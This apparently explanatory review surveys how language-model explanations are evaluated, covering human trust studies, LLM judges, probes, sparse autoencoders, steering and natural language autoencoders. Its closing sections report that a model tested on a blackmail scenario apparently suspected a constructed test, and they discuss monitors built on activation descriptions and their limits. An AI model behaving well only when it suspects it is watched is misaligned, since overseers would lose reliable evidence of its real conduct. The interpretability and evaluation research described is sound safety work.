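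In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people who keep using the same assistant learn when to distrust it. Participants answered puzzles about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. Some had a language model that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

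Conversations were also substantially more persuasive than the model's answer alone. The models were following instructions to argue for a position, so the experiments don't show how often an ordinary chatbot misleads people. But they suggest that argument alone doesn't produce warranted trust, because people's trust depended on the model's accuracy only when something outside the conversation revealed how accurate the model was. Someone who asks a chatbot about a legal or medical problem may not get such feedback for months, if at all.

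### Language models as raters

Studies with people are slow, so many researchers use a language model to rate explanations instead. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*. They were studying whether a model's self-explanations get worse after quantization, which saves memory by storing the model's parameters less precisely.

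Forty-eight native English speakers rated the trustworthiness and coherence of model explanations from 1 to 5. The explanations came from three sizes of Qwen2.5, each in a full-precision version and three quantized ones. They were either written reasons or counterfactual examples, in which the model edits the input slightly so that its answer changes. Three other models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, then rated the same material.

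The human raters generally preferred explanations from the full-precision models. No model judge's ratings of written explanations correlated significantly with the human ratings, and for counterfactual examples the correlations were weak or negative. People rated the largest full-precision model's counterfactual examples 4.30 for trustworthiness, the highest rating of any version. DeepSeek-R1 rated them 2.20 and GPT-OSS-120B 1.67.

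Model judges may still be useful for rating written explanations. The comparison had only 12 points, one for each version of Qwen2.5, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.58 to be significant. The two best correlations were both about 0.5, so there may be a moderate relationship that the study was too small to confirm. The judges also barely distinguished between the written explanations. DeepSeek-R1 gave most versions between 4.7 and 5 for trustworthiness, while people's averages ranged from 2.55 to 3.51.

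Model judges should be checked against people even when they agree with each other. DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the trustworthiness of written explanations had a correlation of 0.86, but neither model's scores agreed with Gemma's, and the two models didn't agree with each other on counterfactual examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that the differences caused by quantization were subtle and that the judges responded to surface features such as fluency and length. Model judges might do better where explanations differ more. But even a judge that reproduced people's ratings exactly would have the weakness found in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people gave the same ratings to explanations of right and wrong answers.

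### What better evaluation would cost

Schuff and colleagues propose three changes. First, they ask researchers to validate each automatic score against people's ratings or behaviour, and to repeat the check periodically in case the score stops working. A new benchmark has too few systems to compare for immediate validation, so the proposal allows a grace period in which researchers use unvalidated scores. Validation results apply only to the group tested. A score that works for high-school students may not work for NLP researchers, so a benchmark with several audiences needs several studies.

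Paying participants need not cost much. Workers in the HotpotQA study spent about half an hour on their 25 questions. At about $15 an hour, close to what Kim and colleagues paid, 30 raters for each of ten systems would cost around $2,250 before fees. Thirty raters per system is six times as many as Schuff and colleagues had. Doctors or lawyers would cost far more, and it may be impossible to recruit 300 of them.

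The second proposal is to evaluate with people directly as often as possible, recording what they do, how they rate the system and what they say about it. Comments can reveal problems that no one thought to measure. One HotpotQA worker could see why the model gave its answer but wrote that the explanation "doesn't provide any useful info in reality". These studies take researchers a lot of time to design because small choices can change the results. In one study that Schuff and colleagues cite, the words people marked as reasons depended heavily on whether the interface let them mark several at once. Simplified tasks are cheaper to run, but they can give the opposite result from real tasks.

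Schuff and colleagues' third proposal is to publish several scores without averaging them. This takes almost no extra work, but the leaderboard may then have no single winner. To rank systems anyway, they use Pareto fronts. A system is on the first front if no other system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Removing those systems and repeating the process gives the second front, and so on. With many scores and few systems, nearly everything can end up on the first front, and a developer can get a system there by making it excel on a single score.

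When they ranked their 15 systems by six human measures, eight reached the first front. These included IRC, 63rd on the official leaderboard, and the artificial system that gave random answers with correct sentences. The artificial system qualified because every system that required as little mental effort took people longer to use. A minimum standard for correct answers would exclude it, but the organisers would then have to decide which measures matter most to the people they have in mind.

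## Explanations drawn from a model's internals

Mechanistic interpretability works with the numbers that a network calculates on the way to its answer, whereas most of the explanations discussed so far come from changing a model's input or asking the model for its reasons. Most of the 13 explainability papers at TrustNLP in 2026 used mechanistic interpretability.

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Qwen3-14B, a language model with 40 layers, each list has 5,120 numbers. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every input, so the film review from the earlier sections has its own set. A model that returned 0.90 for "positive" computed that score from its activations. But they come without labels, and a researcher can misread them.

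### Reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. They might run 1,000 labelled reviews through a model, save one layer's activations for each review, and fit a logistic regression to predict the label. The probe takes a list of activations, *h*, and converts their weighted sum into a probability, as logistic regression did with the words of the film review.

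For example, suppose the list has only three numbers, (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), and the weights are (2, −1, 1). The weighted sum is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. If the probe does well on new reviews, that layer contains information about sentiment, or about something correlated with it.

A probe can find only what someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that converts a list of activations into a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original list from those features. In a common version, the steps are

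$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_1h+b_1),\qquad \hat h=W_2f+b_2$$

and training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The *W*s and *b*s are the autoencoder's parameters, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. For the token "superb", three of 100,000 features might be active, with strengths of 3.1, 1.8 and 0.9 (invented figures).

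The features have no names, so researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and write a label such as "praise". An autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* therefore uses language models to write the labels and introduces five ways to score them. In a common kind of test, another model receives the label and has to pick out the texts that activate the feature.

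Activation steering changes the activations while the model is running. Researchers choose a direction *v*, often by subtracting the average activations for negative reviews from the average for positive ones, and add a multiple of it:

$$h\rightarrow h+\alpha v$$

Changing the model's internal state can change its answer. Suppose that moving the state against the direction *v* lowers the film review's score from 0.90 to 0.40, while equally large changes in other directions leave it near 0.90. The score then depends on something that lies along *v*.

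### A perfect probe and what it detected

Several researchers have used accurate probes as evidence that language models represent different types of reasoning separately. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this inference in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, a paper at the latest TrustNLP workshop. They ran Qwen3-14B on 250 questions from each of three datasets: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from examples) and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). They trained a probe at every layer to identify the type of reasoning from the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe at layer 32 was 100% accurate on held-out questions.

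But every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC-Challenge and every abductive one from αNLI, so a probe that only identified the dataset would also have scored 100%. The datasets differ in subject and wording, and αNLI questions have two answer options while the others have four. The probe was still nearly perfect when αNLI was excluded, so it didn't depend on the number of options.

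Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the effects of format. They fitted a regression that used the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's answer to predict each list of activations, and subtracted the prediction. A probe trained on the remainder got about 33.5% right, where guessing gives 33.3%. They conclude that format explains all of the original result.

This conclusion goes too far. Each dataset stands for one type of reasoning, so subtracting what the dataset predicts also subtracts any average difference between the types. Accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model represented the types separately. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove real information, and they leave a milder version, which removes only the effects of the number of options and the answer length, for future work. They do show that the 100% score was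 not evidence of separate types of reasoning, because differences between the datasets could have produced it.

A better comparison would use deductive and inductive questions with the same subject, wording and number of options. Researchers could also test the probe on datasets it had never seen, where knowing LogiQA's style wouldn't help. The probe also needs a control, because high accuracy may reflect how much a probe can learn rather than what the model represents, as Hewitt and Liang warned in 2019. Training the same probe on randomly assigned labels shows how accurate it can be when the labels have no real pattern.

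Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The closest description was the expected one for 42.5% of answers, which they take to mean that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. With 750 answers, chance alone would rarely give more than about 37%, so there is probably some real difference. That difference may not be in the reasoning, because they measured closeness with the model's own activations, which could again reflect the datasets' subjects and wording.

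### What an intervention adds

A network may represent something that it never uses. Suppose one layer of a sentiment classifier records the number of commas in a review, but no later layer uses that number. A probe could read the comma count perfectly, and a developer might wrongly conclude that commas affect the score. She could discover the mistake by changing the recorded count and seeing that the score stays at 0.90. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists this as a general limit of probes, which detect correlations, not causes.

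Interventions need controls too, because a large enough change in any direction can disturb a model. Sahoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B from one type of reasoning towards another on up to 15 questions that it had previously got wrong, and it then got 40.0% of them right. With random directions of the same size, it got 31.7% right on average, and five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. The probability of a result this good by chance is therefore about (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.286. The experiment gives no good evidence that the direction matters, but with so few questions it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

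In "Single-Layer Activation Edits Easily Corrupt Factual Recall but Rarely Repair It", another TrustNLP paper from 2026, Bugaud changed a model's activations at one layer and checked whether it still recalled facts. The edits often spoiled a correct answer and seldom restored one. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as a fundamental asymmetry in how models store knowledge, but it could just as well come from the test. If recalling a fact takes several steps, damage to any one of them can ruin the answer, whereas a repair at one layer works only if the later steps also go right. Spoiling an answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact is stored at that layer, and restoring it is better evidence.

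Successfully changing a model's answer by editing a layer doesn't prove that the layer stores the fact. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that an edit to a model's parameters can work by opening a "dormant pathway", a route through a layer that normally has no influence on the answer. This would explain an earlier finding that researchers could edit facts through parameters that apparently didn't contain them. Such edits also often fail to carry over to related facts. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still say that it is in France.

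The details of the method also affect the result. In activation patching, researchers damage the input, then restore the original activations at chosen layers to see whether the right answer returns. Earlier work had used this to trace factual recall in GPT-2 XL mainly to its early and middle layers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared two ways of damaging the subject's name: adding random noise to it and replacing it with a similar name. The peak in recovery at those layers was much weaker with replacement than with noise. Noise may produce activations unlike any the model normally has, a problem deletion tests also have with incomplete sentences.

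Researchers must also decide which layer to steer. In a TrustNLP 2026 paper, Al Ghussin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on text in several languages and used them to choose the layer for steering across languages. The choice matters because a direction calculated from English text is likely to work in German only at layers where the model represents the two languages similarly. If steering works better at the chosen layer than at others, that is some evidence that the autoencoder has picked up a real property of the model, but it doesn't confirm the labels on individual features.

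### Whether features are the right units

Hopes for sparse autoencoders were high in 2023 and had faded by 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives some reasons. Teams that decomposed the same model got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no visible connection to religion. Practical tools built on features, such as lie detectors, generally did no better than simpler methods.

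A wrong label can look right if researchers check only the texts that activate a feature most strongly. A stricter test would include texts that activate the feature weakly and texts that fit the label but don't activate it. Accurate rebuilding doesn't show that an explanation is correct either, because an autoencoder might rebuild activations well from features that don't match the steps in the model's calculation.

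In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers may not need to decompose activations. Many had thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, the individual units of a network. Cammarata attributes much of the original evidence for this to design faults in one early image model and to weak tools. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function.

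The essay caused great excitement, including among people at OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls it an important advance but notes that the two figures in the much-repeated claim that the share of interpretable neurons jumped from 1.7% to 90% are not comparable. Knowing each neuron's main function would also not explain how thousands of them combine to produce one answer.

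### Whether tests of outputs miss what is inside

Gupta and colleagues argue that tests of outputs systematically underestimate hidden behaviour, and that evaluators should therefore examine models' internals too. Some of their examples don't support this: benchmark scores inflated by leaked test questions, attacks that automated red-teaming discovered, and models that fail when given more tools. In each case, a better test of outputs could find what a narrow one missed.

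Another example is a 2022 study by Cao and colleagues, which compared measures of fairness based on language models' internal representations with measures based on their outputs. The two often didn't match. The models are now old, but the reason for caution still applies. Suppose one model strongly associates programming with men internally yet recommends men and women equally often, while another has no measurable association but recommends men far more often. Someone who looked only at the internals would choose the model that makes less fair recommendations. A mismatch shows that neither measurement can replace the other, but not that outputs make models look fairer than they are.

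Research on unlearning supports the claim better. The obvious way to check unlearning is to ask the model about what it should have forgotten. According to Gupta and colleagues, a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues found that unlearning methods mainly suppress knowledge while the model is running, but barely change the parameters that carry it, so people can recover the knowledge.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Kholmovaia, 2026) reports that popular methods for editing facts in a model suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. Edits normally succeeded 98% of the time, but the rate fell to 38% when a mask disabled the suppression mechanism during editing.

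Whether this matters depends on the contract. A user who wants correct answers to ordinary questions may lose nothing if an old fact survives unseen, and Shen's case for black-box testing is strong here. But a company that has promised to erase someone's address has broken its promise if an attacker can recover it, and no number of ordinary questions would reveal that.

A model's internals can also give useful warnings about inaccurate answers. In 2024, Gottesman and Geva built a probe that predicts how accurate a model's statements about a subject will be before the model generates a word. Asking the model questions and checking its answers would give the same information more slowly.

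### Putting activations into words

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team previously aimed mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. That has proved difficult. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

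Lindsey reports better progress with tools that translate activations into text. Some return single words. For example, the J++ lens lists concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present it as a preliminary result in *Circuits Updates*. Other tools return sentences, including *LatentQA*, which trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations but needs training examples that come with answers.

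Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without such answers. They use two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives a list of activations, *h*, and writes a description. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the list, giving *ĥ*. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilding, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

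$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here *h̄* is the average list of activations. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 1.0 and rebuilding the activations from descriptions gives an error of 0.3, FVE is 0.7. The trained systems reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the researchers use FVE because nobody knows what a given list of activations encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. FVE is a proxy score that training pushes upwards, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes.

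The two copies might, for instance, develop a private code in which words don't mean what a reader would take them to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

A description could also score well by summarising the text the model was reading, since the activations depend on that text, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. The researchers began by training both copies on summaries of the text, and that alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They also tested whether descriptions contained information that the activations should hold, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training, in one test from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6. But they point out that a language model that simply read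 the input would do very well on all of these tests.

Better evidence comes from editing a description and using the edit to steer the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words. They rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's real activations. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" instead, though some of the lines were odd.

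The edited text contained "mouse", so the steering might merely have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty. Steering with this change produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction, although the edit named no specific number.

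Researchers can also check a description with other methods. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian or another language, the descriptions suggested that it had assumed the users were not native English speakers. The researchers searched its training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their responses had not.

Descriptions also contain many false claims about the text, and further training didn't reduce them. One description of a passage on Korean historical records named a Korean historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than specifics, or when they recur across neighbouring tokens. Readers can check claims about a text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about what the model was planning or suspected that way.

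This is a serious problem for one of the main uses of these tools, finding out whether a model suspects that it is being tested. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer over his affair, but declined. Its written reasoning did not mention suspecting a test, but a description of its activations referred to "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The model's good behaviour may therefore be weaker evidence of how it would act outside a test.

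Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't confirm such a suspicion directly, so they checked whether the signal rose and fell as expected. It appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often after they made a test more realistic. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if even one description referred to a test. If 1% of descriptions did so by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, this rule would wrongly count about 40% of ordinary transcripts. But they counted only 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

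Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models already use tools that describe activations in words. Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
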